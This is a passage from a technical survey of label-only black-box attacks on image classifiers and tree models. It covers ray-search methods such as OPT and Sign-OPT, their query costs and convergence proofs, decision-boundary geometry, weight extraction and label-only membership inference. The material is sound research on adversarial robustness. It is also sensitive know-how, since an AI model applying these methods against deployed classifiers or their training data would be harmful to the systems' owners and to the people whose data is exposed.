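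Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) also note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that adding the same function to every logit leaves the labels unchanged. The labels therefore can't determine the logits, but this ambiguity doesn't affect the margin, because the added function cancels when one logit is subtracted from another.

The margin away from the boundary can differ even more. In the example, the margin is 10 + 3a + 4b, where a and b are the changes to the two inputs. Multiplying it by 1 + a² + b² never changes a label, because this factor is always positive. Both margins are 10 at x0, but at (a, b) = (3, 0) the original is 19 and the new one is 190. On the boundary, where the margin is zero, the factor changes only the length of the gradient. A search for the nearest adversarial image doesn't need that length or the margins away from the boundary.

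An attacker who knows the type of model can recover more. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The logits of such a network are linear within each of many regions, so its decision boundary is made of flat pieces and typically bends where a neuron switches on or off. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, follow the boundary to find these bends and calculate the weights from them. They report extracting 935,370 parameters from a network trained on CIFAR-10. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) had earlier proposed what it called the first attack that could in theory recover the weights from hard labels. According to Carlini and colleagues, that attack needed exponential time, and its experiments covered networks with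 at most four neurons.

The larger result depends on the attacker finding out, for each neuron, on which side of its switching surface it is active. Ito and colleagues point out that, on trained models, Carlini and colleagues tested this step with access to the network's internals. The attack by Ito and colleagues uses only queries, but on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of labels, measured on random Gaussian inputs rather than images. The attacker also has to know the architecture, send input values of any size and rely on high-precision arithmetic. An image service that accepts only pixel values between 0 and 1 does not meet the second condition. Ray search has none of these requirements, but it reveals only the part of the boundary that its rays reach.

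### The price of a real number

If a ray crosses the boundary once, an attacker who queries the point at distance λ along it learns only whether the boundary is closer than λ. With k such answers, the attacker can distinguish at most 2^k cases. Locating a distance between 0 and 5 to within 0.001 means picking one of 5,000 intervals, so 12 queries, which distinguish at most 4,096 cases, are not always enough. Bisection takes 13, so no other choice of points on the ray could improve on its worst case. A score-based attacker gets a number with as many digits from a single query.

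Estimating the full gradient on Inception-v3 with one-sided finite differences takes one distance for θ and one for each of the 268,203 input values. At 14 queries per distance, that comes to about 3.75 million queries, compared with 268,204 if the classifier returned scores.

The attacker also has to measure the distances precisely, because the attack uses the small differences between them. In the example, turning the ray by 0.01 changes its length by 0.044. With a tolerance of 0.001 in each distance, the estimated slope of 4.4 can be off by as much as 0.1. Halving the turn doubles this error, but one more bisection query per distance brings it back down to 0.1.

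One query is enough to check whether the boundary along a new ray is closer than a known distance, as in the choice of a starting direction. An attacker who can make progress with such comparisons does not have to use more queries to measure the distance at every step.

### Noisy copies as a substitute for scores

In place of a probability, Ilyas and colleagues used the share of noisy copies that keep a label, computing each share from 50 copies. Their label-only attack is otherwise the same as their attack on a classifier that returns the top label with its probability. That attack needed a median of 49,624 queries, and the label-only version needed 2.7 million, about 54 times as many. Almost all of the increase comes from the 50 queries needed for each share.

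The share is a rough estimate, however. Near one half, a share from 50 copies has a typical random error of 0.07. Making that error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many copies, whereas three or four more queries make a ray distance ten times as precise.

If the boundary is straight, the share and the distance can each be calculated from the other. Suppose an image lies at distance D from the boundary and the noise in each input is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, so the share of copies that keep their label is Φ(D/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, D is 2. With σ = 2, about 84% of the copies keep their label, which is a useful measurement. With σ = 0.5, only about one copy in 32,000 changes label, so an attacker who sends 50 copies will almost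 certainly see no change.

Ilyas and colleagues used much weaker noise, at most 0.001 per pixel value. On an Inception-v3 input, this noise has a Euclidean length of about 0.3, but its component perpendicular to a flat boundary is typically only about 0.0006. The share therefore changes only in a thin layer around the boundary. Their attack still works because it stays close to the boundary, starting from an image of the target class and moving it towards the original as far as it can while keeping the target label.

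### Distance in place of confidence

Boundary distance can also replace confidence scores in membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to tell whether an image was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about their training images, so the usual attack looks at the score. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) instead estimated the distance to the boundary with HopSkipJumpAttack and predicted that images far from it were training images. In a linear two-class model this loses nothing, because the distance is the logit divided by the length of the weight vector. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the distance gave the right answer for 88.0% of images and the confidence scores for 88.1%, though calling every misclassified image a non-member and every other image a member already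 achieves 83.5%. On MNIST the distance did better than the scores, with 57.8% against 55.7%. On CIFAR-10, matching the scores took about 2,500 queries per image, and with fewer than 300 it worked better to measure how many noisy copies of the image the model classified correctly. Half of the images in these tests were training images, and *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) argues that such balanced tests overestimated the label-only attacks. It found that most of them failed to separate training images from others because their distances were too similar. Score-based attacks can correct for images that are easy to classify by training comparison models, which is harder with labels alone. *OSLO* (2024) also reports that existing label-only attacks find few training images when they must rarely mistake other images for them.

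### Decision trees: a distance without a gradient of the score

Gradient-boosted decision trees have no useful ∇m, because their scores are constant between fixed input thresholds and jump at those thresholds. The margin can therefore go from positive to negative without passing through zero.

The distance still has a gradient along most rays, because it depends only on where the label changes. The boundary of such a model consists of flat faces, each at the threshold of one input. If the ray ends inside the face where the first input has risen by 2, the distance is 2‖θ‖/θ₁, which varies smoothly with θ. The identity also holds there if a smooth function that is zero on the face, such as 2 − a, replaces the margin.

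Cheng and colleagues plotted the distance for a tree model with two inputs and observed that it was continuous, although the classifier was not. The distance is not continuous for every tree model. Suppose that an image is adversarial if the first input has risen by at least 2 and the second by no more than 1, or if the first has risen by at least 5. A ray from the original image that passes just below the corner at (2, 1) reaches the first region at a distance of 2.24. A ray just above the corner misses that region and reaches the second at a distance of 5.59.

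They then ran untargeted attacks on two full-sized models, one for MNIST with 98.09% accuracy and one for HIGGS, a two-class particle physics dataset.

| Dataset | Average queries | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.346 |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.218 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.170 |
| MNIST | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| MNIST | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| MNIST | 32,230 | 0.551 |

On HIGGS, seven times as many queries halved the distortion. On MNIST, six times as many reduced it by only a tenth, and nearly all of that reduction came before the 12,000th query.

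A curve that flattens like this may have reached the smallest possible distortion or stopped above it, and later evidence is mixed. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) compared the attack on tree models with a solver that finds the exact minimum, and describes the two L∞ distortions as comparable. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents an approximate method that found smaller distortions than the label-only attacks on all ten of its datasets. On an MNIST model with 200 trees per class, this method still produced an L∞ distortion 2.07 times the exact minimum, so the label-only attacks' distortions were probably more than twice the minimum on that model. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete even with full access to the trees, and the solver took 375 seconds per image, compared with 0.237 seconds for the approximate method.

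*BOSH* (2019) gives the clearest sign that the original attack got stuck. It added an outer search to the attack and tested it on the same tree models from Cheng and colleagues. The mean distortion fell from 0.169 to 0.103 on HIGGS and from 0.952 to 0.722 on MNIST. The HIGGS starting value agrees with the original experiment, but the MNIST one is much higher than the original 0.551, perhaps because of different test images or query budgets. The improvement was larger than on neural networks. *BOSH* attributes this mainly to local minima, which it finds are more common in the boundaries of tree models. At a local minimum, every small turn makes the ray longer, although a shorter ray exists in some other direction.

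## The shape of the optimisation problem

The attacker looks for the direction θ with the smallest ray distance g(θ). For a 224 × 224 image in three colours, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet, θ has 150,528 entries. There is no formula for g, and each measurement takes a dozen or more queries and slightly overestimates the distance. However, the only constraint on the search is θ ≠ 0. Cheng and colleagues proposed this function in 2018, and Xu and colleagues were still minimising it in 2025.

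### A function on a sphere

Scaling θ by any c > 0 does not change the ray, so g(cθ) = g(θ). The attacker can therefore keep θ at length one and search the unit sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the image space.

Differentiating g(cθ) = g(θ) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives ∇g(θ) · θ = 0, so the gradient is always perpendicular to θ. In the straight-boundary example, θ was (−1, 0) and the gradient was (0, 4.44). Differentiating with respect to θ gives ∇g(cθ) = ∇g(θ)/c, so doubling the length of θ halves the gradient.

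A gradient descent step at right angles to θ makes θ longer, so the same step size then turns the ray less. When θ is twice as long, the gradient is half as long and a sideways step of a given length turns the ray about half as far, so the same step size produces about a quarter of the turn. Rescaling θ to length one after each step prevents this. Cheng and colleagues instead choose a new step size at every step.

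The gradient of g grows without limit near θ = 0. The convergence theorem of Cheng and colleagues assumes that the gradient changes at most in proportion to the change in θ. Unless g is constant, this assumption can hold only at some distance from θ = 0.

### Where the slope is zero

By the gradient formula, ∇g is zero exactly when the margin's gradient is parallel to the ray. The margin's gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so the stationary directions are those whose rays meet the boundary at a right angle. On a smooth boundary, the direction of the shortest ray is stationary, but there may be other stationary directions.

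Suppose the original class fills an ellipse that extends 1 to the left and right of its centre and 2 above and below it, and that x0 lies 0.1 to the right of the centre. Four rays from x0 meet the ellipse at right angles. The ray to the right is the shortest, with length 0.9. The ray to the left has length 1.1 and is only a local minimum, so descent that starts well to the left ends there, with 22% more distortion than necessary. The other two rays point almost straight up and down, have length 2.00 and are local maxima.

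Whether a stationary ray is a local minimum depends on the curvature of the boundary. If the boundary bulges towards x0, a ray that meets it at a right angle is always a local minimum. If the boundary curves round x0, the ray is a local minimum when the radius of curvature is larger than the ray's length in every direction along the boundary. At the left end of the ellipse, the radius is 4 and the ray's length is 1.1, so the ray is a local minimum. At the top, the radius is 0.5 and the length is 2, so it is not. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) states a limit of this kind for the boundary point nearest to an image.

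A convex adversarial region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, has no false minima. Where a ray crosses the boundary at a right angle, the whole region lies beyond the plane that touches the boundary there, so no adversarial image can be closer to the original. But in an untargeted attack the adversarial region is everything outside the original class, and this region is rarely convex. The convergence theorems for ray search guarantee only a gradient close to zero, a condition the leftward ray in the ellipse already meets.

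### Why g is not convex

The strongest guarantees in optimisation are for convex functions, whose graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. The ray distance g is not convex, even within a narrow range of directions, unless it is constant there. To prove this, take an open convex cone on which g is finite. Such a cone is an open set that contains every positive multiple of its members and the line segment between any two of them.

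Suppose that g is convex on the cone, and let x and y be any two of its members.

1. For every t ≥ 0, x + ty also lies in the cone, and g(x + ty) is a convex function of t.
2. For t > 0, dividing the vector by t does not change the ray, so g(x + ty) = g(y + x/t).
3. As t grows, y + x/t approaches y. A finite convex function on an open set is continuous, so g(x + ty) approaches g(y).
4. Once a convex function of t starts to rise, it keeps rising at least as steeply and cannot level off at a finite value. So g(x + ty) never rises, and its starting value g(x) is at least g(y).
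5. Swapping x and y shows that g(y) is also at least g(x). The two are equal, and g is constant on the cone.

In the straight-boundary example, the distance is not a convex function of t. With x = (−0.6, −0.8) and y = (−1, 0), the distance is 2.00 at t = 0, 2.47 at t = 2 and 2.75 at t = 4, and it levels off towards 3.33. If the function were convex, the distance at t = 2 would be at most 2.37, the average of the distances at t = 0 and t = 4.

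The objective's non-convexity does no harm in this example. The adversarial region beyond a straight boundary is convex, so the shortest ray is the only stationary one, and descent with suitable steps finds it. The proof means the standard guarantees for convex functions don't apply, but whether an attack gets stuck depends on the shape of the boundary.

### Jumps

In the earlier example of an adversarial disc with radius 1 and its centre 2 away from x0, the ray at 30° to the line through the centre was tangent to the disc at a distance of 1.73. If there is also a straight boundary behind the disc, 4 away from x0 and perpendicular to that line, a ray just inside 30° still stops at the disc after about 1.73, but a ray just outside misses the disc and reaches the straight boundary after about 4.62.

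An attacker approaching the disc from outside cannot foresee the drop in g, because the slope of g there depends only on the boundary behind the disc. If the nearest point of that boundary lay in another direction, descent would turn away from the disc and miss the much shorter ray.

Cheng and colleagues call g "usually continuous", meaning that a small change in θ usually leads to a small change in g. They support this with plots for three classifiers with two inputs: a neural network, a tree model and a rule that labels a point by whether x₁² + x₂² is at least 0.4. The last is too easy a test because each ray from an x0 inside the circle leaves it exactly once and g is continuous, as it would be for any convex original class. For tree models, the ray past a corner in the previous section is a counterexample.

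The claim holds for most directions whenever the boundary is smooth. By the implicit function theorem, the distance to the boundary varies continuously with direction around every ray whose first contact with the boundary is at a non-zero angle. Sard's theorem implies that rays tangent to a smooth boundary make up a zero share of all directions, so a randomly chosen direction almost never lies exactly on a jump.

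A search can still cross a jump as it moves from one direction to another. With three inputs, the disc becomes a ball, and the jumps form a closed circle of directions around it. Although the circle has no area, every path from outside it to inside must cross it. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* claims more carefully that g is "locally continuous".

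### Infinite plateaus

If no ray in a neighbourhood of directions reaches the adversarial region, g is infinite throughout that neighbourhood, and the attacker cannot use differences or comparisons of distances to decide which way to turn. Labels caused the same difficulty for the original objective, but over images instead of directions.

*Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) argues that targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones because few directions lead to a given target class, whereas moving far enough in any direction always takes the image out of its original class. It says RayS works only for untargeted attacks because directions that lead to a target class are so hard to find, especially when there are many classes.

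The first half of this argument is too strong. With a straight boundary, half of all directions never leave the original class, and pixel limits can end a ray before it reaches the boundary. Paiton and colleagues drew random directions from subspaces chosen because the boundary was close. On CIFAR-10, the boundary lay outside the pixel limits for up to 60% of the directions on an ordinary network. On an MNIST network, the figure was 90% in six-dimensional subspaces. If rays end at the pixel limits, the distance in each of these directions is infinite, even in an untargeted attack.

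A two-dimensional picture can greatly overstate the share of directions from x0 that reach the target region. Suppose the region is a ball that extends 30° to each side as seen from x0. It covers a sixth of all directions with two inputs, about 7% with three, and less than one in 10^45,000 with 150,528. Real target regions need not be ball-shaped and may cover far more directions, so the last figure is not an estimate for real attacks. Starting from an image of the target class gives the attacker a direction with a finite distance to the boundary, but turning too far from it can still lead onto the plateau.

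### What the number of pixels does to a random ray

With 150,528 inputs, the cosine between a random direction and the direction to the nearest boundary point is typically about 1/388 (1/518 for Inception-v3). If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D, the distance to it along a random ray is therefore about 388D.

Among the random rays that meet the boundary, half do so at a distance of more than about 575 D, and only one in twenty does so at less than 198 D.

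The limits on pixel values make these lengths impossible. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack had an average L2 distortion of 1.94 when Cheng and colleagues ran it on an ImageNet network. If D were 1.94 and the boundary flat, a typical random ray would meet the boundary at a distance of about 750. But with pixel values between 0 and 1, no two images are more than 388 apart. Even from a uniformly grey image, where every value is 0.5, a random ray leaves the permitted range at a distance of a little over 40. An untargeted attack that starts from random directions therefore relies on clipping, on a boundary that is not flat, or on both.

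*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to √d. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries and to searches within a random subspace. If the attacker can search only a random subspace of m dimensions, the shortest ray in it is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest ray overall, or about ten times as long when m is 1% of d.

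Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for curved boundaries requires the boundary to be extremely flat, as measured by the radius of the largest ball that fits against it on either side at every point. For a single random direction, this radius must be at least 5d times D, which is more than 750,000 D for an ImageNet input. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they report that their estimates were very accurate for the networks they tested.

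### How curved real boundaries are

Early theory suggested that the decision boundary would be rugged. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that, in networks with random weights, some of the boundary's principal curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers. Principal curvatures measure how sharply a surface bends along a set of perpendicular directions.

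*Classification regions of deep neural networks* measured the curvature of the decision boundary at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two trained networks. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, so the boundary was nearly flat in most directions. The rest were more often negative than positive. Under the paper's formula, a negative curvature means that the boundary curves around the image, so rays close to the shortest one from the image to the boundary are shorter than they would be if the boundary were flat.

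Paiton and colleagues also found mostly negative average curvature near images on ordinarily trained networks, but it is unclear whether they use the same sign convention. They describe a negatively curved boundary as bowing outward, which suggests that it curves round the image. But they apply the limit on the radius to positive curvature, and that limit is needed only where a boundary curves round the image. They also criticise earlier curvature formulas for lacking derivations. One formula they discuss, which also appears in the 2017 paper, uses a matrix that is a projection only if the gradient has length one.

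Their distance measurements don't depend on this sign. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they used full access to the network to find the shortest change that altered the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. On an ordinary network, a change of L2 length 0.25 was enough to alter the label of 98 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth.

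A flat boundary could not produce this result. Once the search has used the direction perpendicular to a flat boundary, every direction at right angles to it runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so with one flat boundary per class the search would end after nine directions, ignoring pixel limits, but it found 50 for every image. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) drew a similar conclusion from changes that fool a network on many images at once, which a flat model did not fully explain.

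This means an attacker has more nearly shortest rays to find than the flat formula predicts. Paiton and colleagues then measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions within each image's subspace. The distance mostly grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. Less often, the boundary was much further away between two of the 50 directions than along either, so a search turning from one to the other would have to pass through longer rays.

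Networks that had also trained on adversarial examples had flatter boundaries, further from the images. For these networks, a change of length 1 crossed the boundary for 60 images along the first direction but only 19 along the tenth. A search with full access to the network found all of these directions, on images with only 3,072 values. The results therefore show that short rays exist, but they don't show that an attacker who sees only labels would find them.

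The directions in which the boundary curves are partly shared between images. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* collected 200 of these directions from a batch of 100 images and measured how much of an adversarial change lay in the subspace they span. For one network, the part inside the subspace had 0.64 times the length of the whole change, compared with 0.25 for random noise. If the boundary were flat, the shortest ray to it within these 200 dimensions would be about 1.6 times as long as the shortest ray overall, compared with about 4 times for 200 random dimensions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) cautions that calling such shared directions "principal directions" is a loose use of the term, because principal directions strictly belong to a single point on the boundary, whereas these are fixed axes with the curvature averaged over many images.

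### Searching with fewer variables

A label-only attacker cannot compute these shared directions but can guess that smooth changes matter more than pixel-by-pixel noise. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this guess in *Less is More* by searching for directions on a coarse grid, such as 16 × 16, and enlarging each one to the full image by interpolation.

Garcia and colleagues base their explanation on the data manifold, a lower-dimensional surface near which natural images are thought to lie. The manifold influences the model's gradients, and the attacker's estimates come from those gradients, so the estimates cannot contain more information about the manifold than the gradients do. In a toy model with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, the information per input fell as the number of inputs rose from 5 to 2,000. They infer that an attacker with fewer variables can learn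 more about the manifold and so find adversarial images closer to it.

This argument is incomplete. The total information in the toy model still rose with the number of inputs, and attackers may learn less than the upper limit on what they can learn, as Garcia and colleagues acknowledge.

Garcia and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 200 images per network, with 25,000 queries and an L∞ limit of 0.031. The table gives their results for HopSkipJumpAttack. The success score is the area under the curve of success rate against queries, scaled so that RayS scores 1 on every network. FID compares the features of a set of adversarial images with those of the originals, and LPIPS estimates how different two images look. For both, a lower value means the images are more similar.

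| Network | Search grid | Success score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | full | 0.832 | 1.989 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 16 × 16 | 0.890 | 0.411 | 0.765 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | full | 0.344 | 1.541 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 16 × 16 | 0.777 | 0.312 | 0.696 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | full | 0.967 | 0.238 | 0.506 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 16 × 16 | 0.950 | 0.088 | 0.538 |
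| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 4 × 4 | 0.485 | 0.016 | 0.642 |

FID fell in every case, which Garcia and colleagues take as evidence that the images lie closer to the manifold. But LPIPS, their other measure of distance from the manifold, rose in every case, though they consider the differences small compared with the variation between images. FID also compares whole sets of images, so it does not show how far any one image is from the manifold. A 64 × 64 grid on the ordinary ImageNet network raised FID to 2.871, higher than with the full search.

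The success scores are better evidence about the search. On ImageNet, searching over a 16 × 16 grid in three colours reduces the number of variables from 150,528 to 768. In a random subspace of that size, the shortest ray to a flat boundary would be about 14 times as long as in the full space, yet HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded more often with the grid than with the full search. On CIFAR-10, where the full search has only 3,072 variables, reducing them to 48 halved the attack's success score.

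Sign-OPT, the only attack in these tests that descends on g with estimated gradients, gained less. On the ordinary ImageNet network, its success score was low either way, 0.142 with the full search and 0.133 with the 16 × 16 grid. On CIFAR-10, the same grid reduced the score from 0.507 to 0.230.

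## Descent with estimated gradients: OPT and Sign-OPT

Gradient descent on the ray distance g(θ) needs an estimate of ∇g at every step. Measuring one distance per input value would take about 3.75 million queries on Inception-v3, so the attacker makes a rough estimate from a few random directions. Cheng and colleagues' two attacks, OPT (2018) and Sign-OPT (2019), both do this. OPT measures how much a small random turn of the ray changes g(θ). Sign-OPT checks only whether the turn reduces g(θ), which takes one query.

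### OPT: differences between measured distances

In OPT, Cheng and colleagues draw a random vector u with Gaussian entries, measure the distance along θ and along θ + βu for a small number β, and compute

ĝ = u · (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β

The fraction approximates the slope of g in the direction u. ĝ points along u if the turn makes the ray longer, and opposite to u if it makes the ray shorter. Either way, g increases along ĝ, so the attacker moves θ in the opposite direction. A single estimate gives no information about the slope in directions perpendicular to u, but the average of the estimates over all u equals the gradient of a smoothed version of g, whose value at θ is the average of g over the nearby vectors θ + βu.

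In the straight-boundary example, θ is (−1, 0), the distance is 3.3333 and the true gradient is (0, 4.44). With u = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 0.01, the distance grows to 3.3696. The slope along u is about 3.63, and the gradient estimate is (2.18, 2.90).

One step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Draw 20 random vectors and measure the distance along θ + βu for each.
2. Average the 20 estimates.
3. Choose a step size η by a line search, which tries several sizes and measures the resulting distances.
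4. Replace θ with θ − ηĝ.

The method's theory is based on a fixed step size, but Cheng and colleagues found that the line search, though it used extra queries, made the attack more stable and removed the need to tune η by hand. They also tried changing one entry of θ at a time, which worked less well than using random vectors.

All the experiments use β = 0.005, but the size of the step βu also depends on the length of u. A standard Gaussian vector with 150,528 entries has a length of about 388, so βu would have a length of about 1.9. Adding it to a θ of length one would turn the ray by more than 60°. Scaling u to length one first reduces the turn to about 0.3°.

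At 14 queries per distance, measuring the 20 new distances takes 280 queries before the line search begins. So even 237,342 queries, the most OPT used in the ImageNet experiments, allow fewer than 850 steps.

### What the OPT theorem guarantees

The convergence theorem assumes that g is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the change in θ. The attack then needs at most on the order of d/δ² iterations to bring the average of ‖∇g‖² over the iterations down to δ². This requires β to be at most of order δ/(dL) and the error in each measured distance to be of order βδ². Each further bisection query halves the error, so this precision takes few extra queries. If g is only Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its value changes at a limited rate but its gradient may not, the number of iterations rises to the order of d²/δ³.

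The published proof has a gap near the end, where it relies on the average of ‖∇g‖ being "clearly" at most δ². When δ is below one, this is stronger than the theorem itself. Measuring distances with a smaller error, of order βδ/√d, makes the bound unnecessary. This takes at most about nine more bisection queries per distance on an ImageNet input, so the result still essentially holds. The smoothness assumption is a more serious limitation, since g can jump where a ray grazes the boundary.

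### OPT on images

Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 100 images per dataset to compare OPT with the Boundary Attack, which walks randomly along the decision boundary. The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Average queries | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 123,407 | 5.98 |
| Boundary Attack | 260,797 | 3.77 |
| OPT | 71,100 | 6.98 |
| OPT | 127,086 | 4.71 |
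| OPT | 237,342 | 3.11 |
| Carlini and Wagner (white-box) | none | 1.94 |

According to the paper's conclusion, OPT needs three to four times fewer queries for similar or smaller distortion. The MNIST results come close to this. OPT reached a distortion of 1.05 after 51,683 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 1.11 after 143,357. On ImageNet the saving looks much smaller. Interpolation between the last two OPT rows suggests that OPT would reach 3.77 after roughly 190,000 queries, about a quarter fewer than the Boundary Attack.

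The Boundary Attack did slightly better than OPT in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. After about 141,000 queries, its mean distortion was 0.221, compared with 0.237 for OPT. The new objective was therefore workable, but OPT used most of its queries for bisection.

### One query for a sign

Sign-OPT avoids these bisections. The attacker already knows the distance v = g(θ) along the current ray and sends the image at the same distance along the new one:

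x0 + v(θ + βu)/‖θ + βu‖

If this image is adversarial, the new ray has reached the adversarial region by distance v, so g(θ + βu) is at most v by the definition of g. If the image is not adversarial, the attacker concludes that the new ray is longer, but this can be wrong because the ray may have entered the adversarial region and left it again before v. Cheng and colleagues record the answer as a sign, −1 for a shorter ray and +1 for a longer one.

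The table shows both attacks on the straight-boundary example, starting from θ = (−1, 0) with β = 0.01 and three unit vectors u. OPT multiplies each u by the measured slope, and Sign-OPT multiplies it by the slope's sign.

| u | New distance | OPT's estimate | Label at 3.3333 | u times the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 3.3696 | (2.18, 2.90) | original | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 3.3067 | (−2.13, 1.60) | adversarial | (−0.8, 0.6) |
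| (−0.96, −0.28) | 3.3211 | (1.18, 0.34) | adversarial | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Sum | | (1.23, 4.84) | | (0.76, 1.68) |

The true gradient points along (0, 1). Its cosine similarity is 0.97 with OPT's sum and 0.91 with the sum of signed vectors. OPT needs about 42 queries to find the three new distances, while Sign-OPT needs only three queries.

Subtracting twice the signed sum from θ gives (−2.52, −3.36), which is parallel to (−0.6, −0.8), the direction of the shortest ray. This is easy with only two inputs, because the ray can turn just two ways and any downhill step of the right size reaches that direction.

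With many inputs, the attacker has to know v very precisely. If the gradient still had length 4.44 but the image had 150,528 inputs, a typical unit vector u would be almost perpendicular to the gradient, and turning the ray by 0.01 would change its length by only about 0.0001. Bisection can overshoot the boundary by up to its tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, the test image would usually be adversarial whichever way the ray had turned, so nearly every sign would be −1. Ten more bisection queries reduce the tolerance to about a millionth, which is small enough. Sign-OPT needs these extra queries only once per step, when it measures v, but OPT would need them for each of its 20 new distances.

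### From signs to a search direction

With s_q for the sign belonging to the vector u_q, Sign-OPT estimates the gradient as

ĝ = (1/Q) Σ s_q u_q, summed over q = 1, …, Q

and moves θ against it. As in OPT, a line search sets the step size. The attacker then measures the new distance in full and starts the next step from there. Cheng and colleagues settled on Q = 200 after trying several values on a few examples. Smaller values gave noisier estimates and slower progress, and larger ones made each step expensive, but the final distortion did not depend on Q.

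The signs contain no information about the length of the gradient, because doubling g everywhere would double ∇g and leave every sign unchanged. The line search sets the step size, so it needs only a direction from the gradient estimate.

The same signs allow a second estimate of the gradient. Each sign shows which side of the plane perpendicular to u_q the gradient lies on, so the attacker can look for a vector z on the correct side of all Q planes. A support vector machine (SVM) solves the same problem when it separates two classes of points, and the attack that uses this estimate is called SVM-OPT. It takes the shortest z for which s_q(z · u_q) ≥ 1 for every q. The paper prints the condition as z · u_q ≥ s_q, which must be an error, because when s_q is negative it would also allow vectors on the wrong side.

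For the three vectors in the example, the shortest z is (0.4, 2.2). Its cosine with the gradient is 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the plain sum and 0.97 for OPT. Yet Cheng and colleagues found the two attacks very similar on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

If the vectors u_q have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the shortest z is the plain sum Σ s_q u_q. Two hundred random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the SVM can barely improve on that sum, which explains why the two methods are similar. They may still perform differently in some implementations. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* reports a mean distortion after 20,000 queries of 10.3 for SVM-OPT and 8.3 for Sign-OPT.

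Cheng and colleagues also used the sign query in ZO-SignSGD, a method for score-based attacks that keeps only the sign of each entry of its gradient estimate. This reduced the number of queries there too, but Sign-OPT still did better, which they attribute to its use of the sizes of the entries of u_q as well as their signs.

### A bound that stops shrinking

The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT again assumes a smooth g. It also assumes that the gradient has bounded length and that the noise in the gradient estimates has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. After T steps, the expected length of the gradient is then of order

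√d/√T + d/√Q

The first term shrinks as the attack continues, but the second depends only on Q, the number of sign queries per step. With Q = 200, d/√Q is about 217 on CIFAR-10 and about 10,600 on ImageNet. Reducing it to 1 would require Q = d², which is more than 22 billion queries per step for an ImageNet input. The theorem omits constant factors, so these values don't predict the gradient's length, but it clearly can't explain why 200 queries per step are enough.

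The second term arises because the proof treats the Q signs as votes and bounds the probability that they give the wrong sign for each individual entry of the gradient. With 200 votes on 150,528 entries, many of the estimated entry signs must be little better than chance. Descent only needs a vector that points uphill overall, and Σ s_q u_q always does when the signs s_q are correct. Its inner product with ∇g is then the sum of the absolute values |∇g · u_q|, which no u_q can reduce.

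### Why signs beat differences

The cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true gradient, γ, measures how closely their directions align. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure* derives the expected value of γ² for random orthonormal vectors u_1, …, u_Q. We write c_q for the cosine of the angle between u_q and the true gradient.

The sum Σ s_q u_q has length √Q, and therefore γ = (|c_1| + … + |c_Q|)/√Q. Squaring this gives Q terms of the form c_q² and Q(Q − 1) products of two different absolute values, all divided by Q. The expected value of c_q² is 1/d, and the expected value of each product is 2/(πd). The result is

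E[γ²] = (2(Q − 1)/π + 1)/d

If the estimate uses exact slopes instead of signs, it is the projection of the gradient onto the span of the vectors. Then γ² is the sum of the c_q², and its expected value is Q/d.

For the same vectors, signs thus keep about 2/π, or 64%, of the squared cosine. The cosine itself falls by only a fifth. But a sign costs one query and a slope costs at least ten, as these figures for CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 input values show:

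| Estimate from 200 queries | Directions tested | Root-mean-square cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, one query each | 200 | 0.20 |
| Differences, ten queries each | 20 | 0.08 |

Finite differences would be more efficient than signs only if each difference took fewer than π/2 (about 1.6) queries, which bisection can't achieve. OPT draws its vectors independently instead of making them perpendicular, but this has little effect with 20 vectors in 3,072 dimensions.

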